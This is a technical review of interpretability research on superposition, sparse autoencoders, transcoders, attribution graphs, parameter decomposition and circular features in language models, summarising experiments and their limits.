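In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons on 100 inputs to test a method that splits a network's weights into parts. Each input was between −1 and 1 and usually zero, and for every input x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, in which each input had a fixed random direction, carried x past the neurons, so the neurons only had to compute ReLU(x). An obvious solution without sharing neurons is to give 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this baseline, so it seemed to be computing more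 than 50 functions.

Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, and they gave it a separate name, "compressed computation".

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the gain to the residual stream. Each input had a random direction in the stream, and these directions typically overlapped by about 0.03. The neurons had to correct the resulting interference as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, their target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M comes from the overlaps and mixes other inputs into each output.

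They then trained networks directly on this target and varied M. Without mixing, the networks did no better than the baseline on sparse inputs. A network that had learned with mixing fell back to the baseline as soon as training continued without mixing. Random mixing worked about as well as the original kind, and the error was lowest when the entries of M were typically about 0.03.

That is strong evidence that the mixing produced the gain, though Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain how the network used the mixing. Weights they built by hand from M alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did.

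On the clean task, sharing neurons can match the baseline's squared error but can't improve on it. If only one input is active at a time, with value 1, the network's outputs for the 100 possible inputs form a 100-by-100 table, with one row per input. The correct table has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. But every row of the network's table is a weighted sum of the same 50 lists of output weights, so the table has a rank of at most 50. No table of that rank can have a total squared error below 50. The baseline has exactly 50, because half its rows are perfect and each of the others is off by 1 in one place.

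Mixing makes the correct table larger along some directions and smaller along others. A network could then reproduce the 50 largest directions and drop the rest, with a loss below 50 if the mixing is small. This fits another observation by Bhagat and colleagues, that the neurons' weights lie mostly in the space of those 50 directions.

### A different error measure

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual stream's contribution, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily relative to small ones. Suppose one network is wrong by 0.7 on every feature, and another is wrong by 1 on half the features and exactly right on the rest. Their average squared errors are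 nearly equal (0.49 and 0.5), but with the fourth power, the first network's average is about half the second's (0.24 and 0.5).

When trained on squared error, their network computed 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignored the rest. Training on the fourth power of the error instead made it compute all 100 about equally well, with a fourth-power loss about 1/28 of the baseline's. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly across the functions.

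Each input strongly activated a group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the groups of 10 to 12 inputs. The researchers copied the activations from one input's group onto another input's group of the same size. The second input's output was the largest in every case, so the group identifies the feature.

A much simpler network, with the same groups but only three adjustable numbers, had a loss 1.13 times the trained network's. Groups that the researchers designed did equally well when the overlaps were small, while random groups with larger overlaps raised the loss to 1.9 times the trained network's. The exact choice of neurons for each input therefore matters little as long as the overlaps are small.

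This is good evidence that a trained layer can compute more functions than it has neurons. The computation is imprecise, since an active feature's output averages only 81% of the correct value. Lowering that output reduces the leakage into the many outputs that should be zero. The task is also very simple, because each function depends on a single input, so the network never has to combine two features. Language models are trained on the probability they give to the next token, not on squared or fourth-power errors, so neither result carries over to them directly.

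Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, repeated the comparison with 400 small networks, up to 400 neurons wide. They measured how many features can be active at once before at least one becomes impossible for any linear rule to detect reliably. After training with squared error, the limit was one. With the fourth power, it rose from about 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest. But the trained networks' lead over codes from untrained networks shrank from 42% in the narrowest to 18% in the widest.

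The choice of task matters too. In *neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026), Gibson trained a small network to report which inputs were active, regardless of their size, and it also seemed to learn sparse on-off codes. Gibson cautions that results from a toy network aren't direct evidence about larger models.

### Networks that learn logic

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) looked for shared codes in networks that have to combine inputs. One network had 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The inputs formed eight pairs, and the output had to be true whenever both inputs in any pair were active.

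The weights looked random until the researchers placed the two inputs of each pair side by side and looked only at the neurons that push the output towards "true". They could then see that both inputs in a pair had nearly identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both connected positively to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these neurons had a negative bias, so it responded strongly only when both inputs were active, as in Adler and Shavit's design. Neuron 4 did this for four different pairs. Inputs 3 and 4, which aren't a pair, still activated two shared neurons when both were active, but another neuron cancelled much of the effect by pushing the output towards "false".

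The network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, so each pair could have had its own neuron, but the trained network still had neurons shared between pairs. Adler and colleagues suggest that solutions with overlapping groups far outnumber those without, so training is more likely to land on one of them. This counts against the capacity explanation, at least as a complete account, because these neurons were polysemantic even though features did not outnumber them.

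Sharing neurons doesn't by itself show that a network computes more features than it has neurons. In a second experiment, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons on formulas with more and more four-input clauses. Training errors began to build up when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons, so these networks shared neurons without gaining much capacity. However, conditions for sharing were poor, since four to six of only 32 inputs were active at a time.

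In *Compressed Computation* (2025), Newgas trained networks on the all-pairs task itself, and they learned to compute many more ANDs than they had neurons. A typical network had 1,000 neurons to compute 4,950 ANDs from 100 inputs, three of them active. Newgas gave more weight to the rare cases in which one or both inputs in a pair were active, because errors on the many inactive pairs would otherwise have dominated training. The results were noisier when the networks had fewer neurons. With ten or more active inputs, the networks began to use cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs in a pair.

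In the learned circuit, every neuron was connected to every input, with a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25, unlike in the sparse circuit that Hänni and colleagues had designed. For any pair of inputs, some neurons have two positive weights, some have two negative weights, and the rest have one of each. The readout adds the average output of the first two groups and subtracts that of the mixed group. These terms cancel when one input is active, but when both are active, only the neurons with two positive weights respond, so nothing is subtracted. The networks used this arrangement even when they had enough neurons to assign one to each pair.

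*computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes another mixed result. A network trained to recognize valid pairs of first name and surname only partly used the mechanism from the handcrafted solution.

### What an untrained layer already provides

Training has to do little to produce Newgas's circuit. Hänni and colleagues prove that the AND of every pair of inputs can already be read from a wide enough layer with random weights, again if few inputs are active.

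A simplified version with random weights of +1 and −1 shows why. For any two inputs, about half the neurons have weights of the same sign, and the rest have weights of opposite signs. If both inputs are active, a neuron with two positive weights outputs 2 and one with two negative weights outputs 0, so the same-sign neurons average 1. The opposite-sign neurons output 0 because their weights cancel. If only one input is active, both groups average 0.5. Subtracting the opposite-sign average from the same-sign average therefore gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise, which shrinks as the layer gets wider.

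A probe trained on a language model's neurons might detect "this text is in French and mentions a dog" even if the layer's weights were random. Researchers could therefore find thousands of such combinations, more than the layer has neurons, and still not know whether the model computes any of them for a purpose. Probes on language models have been found to detect arbitrary combinations of the form "one or the other but not both", and Hänni and colleagues think this may be because such combinations can be detected even in a layer with random weights.

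The claim that a network computes more features than it has neurons must therefore count only features that later parts of the network use. Otherwise, it would be true of almost any wide layer, trained or not, and would reveal nothing about what networks learn.

### The evidence from language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026) that the evidence for this kind of computation in language models was only theoretical, and they tested a prediction of the theory. If a network computes with features in superposition over many layers, it should suppress interference while letting real features through. It should therefore react more to a shift in its activations along one feature's direction than to an equally large shift along a mixture of two.

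The researchers changed the residual stream early in the model and measured how far they had to push it before a late layer changed by a set amount. They obtained candidate feature directions by comparing matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Their fitted formula implies that an equal mixture of two such directions, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each, requires a push about 5% larger than a single direction does. For random directions the difference is below 1%, and the formula's maximum is 41%. They found the effect for the prompt-based directions in six models from different families, and for the most active SAE latents in the one model where they tested those.

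The effect is consistent but small, possibly because the candidate directions only approximate the real ones. In a toy network with known features, the corresponding figure was 12–15%, and it shrank as the researchers rotated the directions away from the true ones. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention other possible explanations for the result: models may just have learned to be robust to small disturbances, or may pull unusual activation vectors back towards the region where ordinary ones lie. A network could also correct errors in stored features without computing more new features than it has neurons.

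So it is still an open question whether language models can compute more features than they have neurons. LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup* page, which collects research on the subject, describes the field as studying how "(and if)" networks do this.

A direct demonstration would have to start with a single layer. Each layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, so a researcher would need to find more than 3,072 features that one layer computes and that can't already be read from its input. On ordinary text, later weights would have to use these features more than they use the combinations that a random layer offers. Changing one neuron should slightly disturb several features, and moving a pattern of activations from one group of neurons to another should change which feature the later layers respond to, as it did in the network with 50 neurons.

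The claim would be weaker if most of a layer's effect on the output came from features with dedicated neurons. Some evidence from late 2026 points that way, suggesting that neurons in language models rarely serve two unrelated functions at once. The claim would also be weaker if researchers could explain nearly all of a layer's effect with fewer features than neurons, even if those features shared neurons as they did in the 16-neuron logic network.

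## Is there one set of directions around which the network is organized?

Nobody has found such a set. If one exists, good methods should converge on it, and it should account for nearly all of the network's computation. Dictionaries of directions trained on the same model agree far more than chance would predict, but large ones agree less than small ones. When Anthropic researchers replaced a language model's neurons with a learned dictionary, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of moderately hard prompts.

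### Do two training runs agree?

A simple test is to train an SAE twice, starting from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this on one nonlinear layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. Each SAE had about 33,000 latents. They paired every latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents.

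Chance can't explain this much agreement. The closest of 33,000 random directions in this model's 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15 to a given latent. But if both SAEs had found the network's true directions, nearly all of their latents should match. Training more SAEs helped only a little. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

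Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent matched with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would not have found the first latent.

Agreement between dictionaries depends heavily on which ones are compared. Leask and colleagues trained two small dictionaries of 3,072 latents on GPT-2, and 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries agreed less within a single Pythia model. If larger dictionaries were approaching a complete list, we would expect them to agree more. But longer training increased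 agreement, so some of the large dictionaries may have needed more data. SAEs with the classic sparsity penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs.

Training end-to-end SAEs to preserve the model's output was not enough to determine their directions, even though this might seem more likely to find the directions that the network uses. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training worked about equally well with two different seeds. But as Shi and colleagues note, the latents differed from seed to seed unless training also rewarded matching the activation vectors of later layers.

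SAEs can also end up with similar directions partly because they started from the same initial values. Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains some earlier reports of matching latents. Their suspicion is reasonable, since SAEs can score well even when their directions stay close to their initial values.

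In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a latent similar to each one they studied would appear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information useful for rebuilding activation vectors and predicting text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters. But together they occupied small subspaces that reappeared from run to run.

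For example, suppose one SAE covers a plane with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can rebuild any point in the plane from at most two active latents. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.5, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches. The 42% figure may therefore understate how much two runs agree. However, a network that uses a whole plane in this way is not organized around any particular directions within it.

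### What changes as dictionaries grow

Larger dictionaries often split one latent into several. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

To see why this happens, suppose that every base64 token's activation vector has a component of 1 along some direction g, and a component along a second, perpendicular direction that is 0.3 for digits and -0.3 for letters. A single latent along g leaves a squared error of 0.09 on every token. Separate latents for digits and letters leave no error, and still only one is active on each token. The larger dictionary therefore gets a better score by splitting base64, whether or not the network treats letters and digits differently.

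Splitting can improve the score even when the data have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data that formed two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". An SAE with a latent for each needs both to be active on the word "short". It could instead give the "short" latent a direction halfway between the two and turn the S latent off for that word. The reconstruction is still exact, but only one latent is active instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty as the "red circle" latent did in the example of colored shapes. The S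 latent still responds to "snake" and "sun", so someone who looked at its strongest examples would not notice that it misses "short".

Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B, as Shi and colleagues recount. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", but a latent for that word did. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, so the latent had absorbed the letter. In their wider survey, absorption became more common as dictionaries grew larger and sparser. These tests covered only first letters, so they do not show how often absorption happens with other concepts.

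Dictionaries that are too small have the reverse problem and combine separate features into one latent. If "thunder" and "lightning" usually occur together and the dictionary has room for only one latent for them, a mixture of the two gives the lowest error. Allowing too few latents to be active at once can also cause this mixing.

If a larger dictionary kept the old latents and only added new ones, its growth would not be evidence against a single set of directions. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if a latent adds something that was missing, and gets worse if the smaller SAE already represents the same thing, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

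They found both kinds. An SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match in an SAE half its size. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Latents like this show only that the smaller SAE was incomplete. Other latents in the larger SAE were variants of latents in the smaller one, and some resembled several at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

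To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activation vectors. The second SAE had 2,304 directions, with about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance in the GPT-2 directions. Random directions would explain about 5%. The latent for Albert Einstein was partly a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

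This is good evidence that large dictionaries reuse a smaller set of directions, but weaker evidence that their latents are not atomic. The other 45% of the variance could be what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists, and the network might use it directly. Related directions can also share a component without being built from it. Shi and colleagues point out that the second SAE was fitted to the dictionary's weights and that nobody tested its parts by changing the network's activations.

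### Is the training objective to blame?

Flaws in the SAEs could explain all of this. The "short" example has two features at right angles, so absorption can occur in a network with a clear set of directions and no superposition at all. Smith's colored shapes show that the same is true of combinations. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to a training objective with many local optima, solutions that small changes can't improve. Better training might therefore still reveal the true directions.

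Some evidence supports this reply. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild each activation vector from the first part of its dictionary alone, then from a larger part, and so on. A latent for "short" in a later part therefore can't replace the S latent in an earlier one. In one comparison on Gemma, this reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. But the researchers chose the nesting, so the result doesn't show that the network has the same hierarchy.

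This reply can be used to excuse any failure, since one can always say that a better objective would have made two disagreeing dictionaries agree. We can test the reply only with a method that has already found the true directions in cases where they are known, including cases where features are related to one another and differ greatly in frequency. No method seems to have done this yet. Chanin tried several SAEs on artificial data with related features, and the average similarity between the learned directions and the true ones they were matched with ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

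If a method did pass, two runs of it on the same language model would fairly refute the idea of a single set of directions if they found clearly different directions but predicted the effects of changes to the network equally well. Someone who still said that a better method would find the true directions would no longer be making a testable claim.

Agreement between dictionaries wouldn't show that they are right either. If the training objective rewards absorption, every run may absorb the same letter features into the same word features. The 94% agreement between small GPT-2 dictionaries could mean that both are right or that both made the same mistakes.

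### What SAEs leave out

One set of directions might account for the network's computation even if methods kept finding slightly different versions of those directions. It therefore also matters how much of the computation the dictionaries leave unexplained.

For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents in the dictionary. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The formula implies that no dictionary of this kind, of any size, would get below 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation, and a different kind of dictionary might go lower.

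Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also needed a constant term to fit their SAE errors, and suggested that part of an activation vector may have no sparse structure. As a control, they trained SAEs on random noise. Going by their fitted exponents, doubling the dictionary size reduced the part of the error that depends on it by about 16% for GPT-2's vectors and by only 3% for noise. A larger dictionary would therefore barely reduce the error from a noise-like component in the vectors.

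But the remainder is partly predictable. Engels and colleagues used a linear map to predict this error from the activation vector, and the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, averaged over coordinates, depending on the dictionary. A similar prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that length. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail in the same contexts as smaller ones.

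Predictable error doesn't necessarily mean undiscovered features. If an SAE rebuilt every vector at 90% of its length, the error would be a tenth of the vector, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. A property active on nearly every token would also leave a predictable error if the sparsity penalty discouraged a latent for it. The dictionary would then be missing a real property because that property isn't sparse.

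Chess allows a more direct check because researchers know what is on the board. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, trained SAEs on a network that predicts chess moves. Linear probes detected properties of the board with an average score of 0.98, while the best single latents scored 0.48. Using groups of latents to reconstruct the board raised the score to 0.85. Together, the latents contained most of the information, but they divided it up differently from the way people describe the board.

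### Replacing a model's neurons

An SAE describes what is in a layer but not how the network computed it. Tracing a computation from latent to latent is hard because a latent's direction usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to get around this. A transcoder is trained to produce a nonlinear layer's output from that layer's input, using many more latents than the layer has neurons but activating only a few at a time.

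This makes connections easy to calculate. If latent i has value zᵢ and writes along direction dᵢ, and a later latent j reads along direction uⱼ, then i directly contributes zᵢ(dᵢ·uⱼ) to the input of j. The factor dᵢ·uⱼ is fixed because it depends only on the transcoders' weights.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the largest test so far of whether such latents can account for a language model. They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model, with up to 10 million latents, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. Each latent reads the input to one nonlinear layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

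In the full replacement model, the latents replace all the neurons. The attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, stay the same. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. These excluded easy prompts, where the model was more than 80% confident, and prompts that the model got wrong. The result is impressive, since errors in early layers carry over into all the later ones, but the replacement is still far from capturing nearly all of the computation.

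To study a single prompt, they built a local replacement model that corrects these errors by adding an error term at each layer and position, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. It also keeps the original attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. The local model always matches the original exactly, but only because the error terms contain everything the latents missed. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the local model's active latents influence one another and the output. Error terms have no incoming connections in the graph, so it doesn't show what produced them.

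For the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output, weighted by strength, passed only through latents, and the rest passed through at least one error term. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% avoided error terms. The difference seems to come mostly from path length, which averaged 2.3 steps for the 18-layer model and 3.7 with separate transcoders. The share of each latent's input that didn't come from error terms was similar, at 80% and 78%. If every step avoided error terms at those rates, about 60% and 40% of the influence would avoid them along the whole path, which is close to the reported figures.

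### What happened in the real model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. They multiplied the values of groups of related latents by −1, then checked whether later latents and the output changed as the graph implied.

| Prompt | Reversed group | Expected from the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" | "Digital" or "Analytics" | Weaker latents for writing "DA" | As expected |
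| Name Michael Jordan's sport | "Michael Jordan" | "Basketball" less likely, "sport" latents mostly unaffected | As expected |
| 36 + 59 | "ends in 6" | Last-digit latents weaker, size latents mostly unaffected | As expected |
| 36 + 59 | "about 30" | Size latents weaker, last-digit latents mostly unaffected | As expected |

In the addition case, according to the graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum on one path, works out its last digit on another, and then combines the two. When the researchers reversed the "ends in 6" latents, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But when they reversed "ends in 9", it answered 91, where the same reasoning would give 92. The graph correctly identified which paths were separate but didn't fully explain the model's answers.

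This is the best positive evidence for the organization claim. The latents came from a general method, without any instruction about acronyms or arithmetic, and they correctly indicated what would happen inside the original model. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, reports that researchers at several other organizations have since replicated and extended the work.

The tests were still fairly lenient. Latents are never negative on ordinary inputs, so reversing them produces vectors that would not normally occur in the model. For each group in the acronym test, the researchers chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect on the output. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so the intervention could not change which tokens the model attended to. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspected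 that it mainly affected attention.

The method also doesn't work on every prompt. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they had to group latents by hand. For example, three latents for different spellings and contexts were active on the word "Digital", but all three mattered only because the word begins with D. Splitting had produced three latents for a single part of this computation.

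Connections that hold for all prompts are also hard to identify, because millions of latents write to the same residual stream, and two that are never active together can have a strong connection by accident. The strongest connections of a latent for naming games included many with no apparent link to games. When Ameisen and colleagues weighted each connection by how often the two latents were active together, more of the strongest connections made sense. Even a correct list of directions would therefore not be enough to show how a network works, because researchers would also need to know which latents are active together.

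A replacement can also produce the right output through steps the network doesn't use. Suppose a network computes B from A and then C from B. A cross-layer latent for A can write both B and C, which takes fewer active latents than computing C from B. According to the resulting graph, suppressing B should leave C unchanged, but in the network C would disappear. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this shortcut in a small logic network and finds that common sparsity penalties encourage it. Its evidence from language models is preliminary.

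### Looking for the parts in the weights

Parameter decomposition is based on the idea that a network's parts are in its weights, and that activation vectors only show what those parts produce. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the first method of this kind on toy networks, but it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to use on larger ones. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical version. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) developed it further and applied it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

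The method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that should add up to the original weights. Each piece measures how much of one direction its input contains and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. So each piece still involves directions, but it is part of the mechanism itself. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

During training, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each position in the text. The method tries to keep the number of needed pieces small. It also requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is wholly or partly removed, and it searches for the combinations whose removal would change the output most.

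Because the test allows any combination of pieces to be removed, it detects pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unnecessary. Removing only one shifts the output by 5, so this test counts both as necessary. The test also discourages splitting one general piece into specialized ones. If ten specialized pieces each did the general piece's job in a different context, the output would be right with only the appropriate one active, but much too large with the other nine left in place.

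Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. When it ran with only the needed pieces, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. When OpenAI replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents, the result was equivalent to about 10% of GPT-4's training. The comparison is rough because the two models are so different, but Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every layer of the smaller model.

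The pieces also cover attention, which transcoders leave out. In one attention layer, most pieces spanned several attention heads, which researchers usually study separately. Removing one such piece greatly reduced the model's attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others had little effect.

Parameter decomposition behaved as the organization claim predicts when the dictionary size changed. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the model always used between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. Transcoders, by contrast, used more latents whenever more were available. In a transcoder with 4,000 latents, 57% of those in use had more than one match in a version with 32,000. The corresponding figure for the pieces was 2.7%.

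Seeds gave a less encouraging result. The table shows how similar each direction was, on average, to its closest match in a second run:

| Method | What training tried to match | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, one per layer | Each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Transcoders, one per layer | The model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | The model's final output | 0.35 |
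| Parameter decomposition, directions read | The model's final output | 0.52 |
| Parameter decomposition, directions written | The model's final output | 0.48 |
| Parameter decomposition before training | – | 0.13 |

The similarity was 0.28 for whole pieces, which match only if both of their directions match. Two runs find about the same number of pieces, but not the same ones. Like SAEs, the transcoders are more similar across runs when they are trained to reproduce each layer than when they are trained only to produce the right final output.

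But the more stable method isn't always the more faithful one, even when it preserves the model's final output. Bushnaq and colleagues trained sets of transcoders to preserve that output while each transcoder received the original model's activation vectors. The best set raised the loss by only 0.18, but the increase was roughly 3 when each transcoder instead received the output of the ones before it. Transcoders trained under the second condition failed under the first. The transcoders had learned to suit their training conditions rather than simply to copy what each layer does. With parameter decomposition, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions.

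However, the decomposition fails its strictest test. The divergence between the model's original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces, and 40 after 320 steps. The researchers don't think a good decomposition has to survive every search of this kind, but they expect that much better robustness is possible. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they described the approach as more or less ready for larger models.

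Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that there is only one correct decomposition. Networks may learn so well because many different solutions work, and the group thinks it quite possible that many sets of pieces describe the same network equally faithfully. The organization claim would then be false, even if all those sets were useful. The disagreement between seeds doesn't prove this yet, since two runs can also differ because neither has found a faithful decomposition.

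## What if some features are not single directions?

Some features probably need more than one dimension. In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line along a curve that twists through six dimensions. Such cases contradict the view that every feature is a single direction, but they are compatible with the reconstruction claim and with a readout claim that allows planes and other small subspaces. Some small recurrent networks depart further from the hypothesis by storing information in the size of a vector instead of its direction, but nobody has shown that a large language model does this.

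### Days and months on a circle

A two-dimensional pattern may be just two one-dimensional features side by side. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they vary independently. Dog breed is reducible because each breed could have its own direction, with only one active at a time. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position, and most points have both coordinates nonzero.

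The researchers used SAEs to look for such features. Two latents could cover a plane, but both would have to be active to reach most points on a circle. The sparsity penalty is lower when many latents point to different parts of the circle, because fewer are active at once. These latents have similar directions, so the researchers grouped a dictionary's directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

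They then tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers moved the point on the circle from one day or month to another and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. They also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

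At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted to these prompts. The new answer scored 2.01 higher than the old one with the SAE's plane, and 2.58 higher with the fitted plane. When the same two planes were used at layer 6, the new answer still scored 2.32 higher with the SAE's plane, but the two answers scored about the same with the fitted one.

These results contradict the original hypothesis, in which every feature has one direction and one value. Engels and colleagues proposed instead that an activation vector is a sum of many sparse features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace, and that these subspaces are nearly orthogonal. The reconstruction claim still holds in a looser form, since an SAE can rebuild the circle from single directions, but those directions are not nearly orthogonal. If the days were evenly spaced on a flat circle, the directions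 for neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62.

The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind. They did not know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or went undetected by their method.

### Adding and scaling

Olah replied in the July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that *Toy Models of Superposition*, of which he was a co-author, had run two claims together. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and he thought this one mattered much more. It has two parts:

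- **Addition.** When two features are present, the activation vector contains the sum of what each would contribute alone.
- **Scaling.** Making a feature's contribution longer or shorter changes how intense the feature is, but not what it means.

A circle can meet both conditions. Each point on it defines a ray from zero. Moving along the ray changes the intensity, while moving around the circle changes the meaning. The circles in GPT-2 fit this description, since the latents' overall intensity set the radius. Training a probe for "Tuesday" still yields a direction, because Tuesday is one ray. Olah therefore thought most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change.

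He also asked when a circle is one feature rather than a collection of one-dimensional ones. He suggested that continuity would be some evidence for a single feature, for example if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues reported a similar result in Mistral 7B, where "very early" on a given day moved the point on the circle towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

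### A ring or seven spokes?

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this test with more controls, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same shifts, but the largest for any clock time was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The time of day lay almost entirely along another direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekdays.

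They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and looked at which hour it predicted. Moving the weekday's vector halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along the direction that separated early from late changed it by one to two hours.

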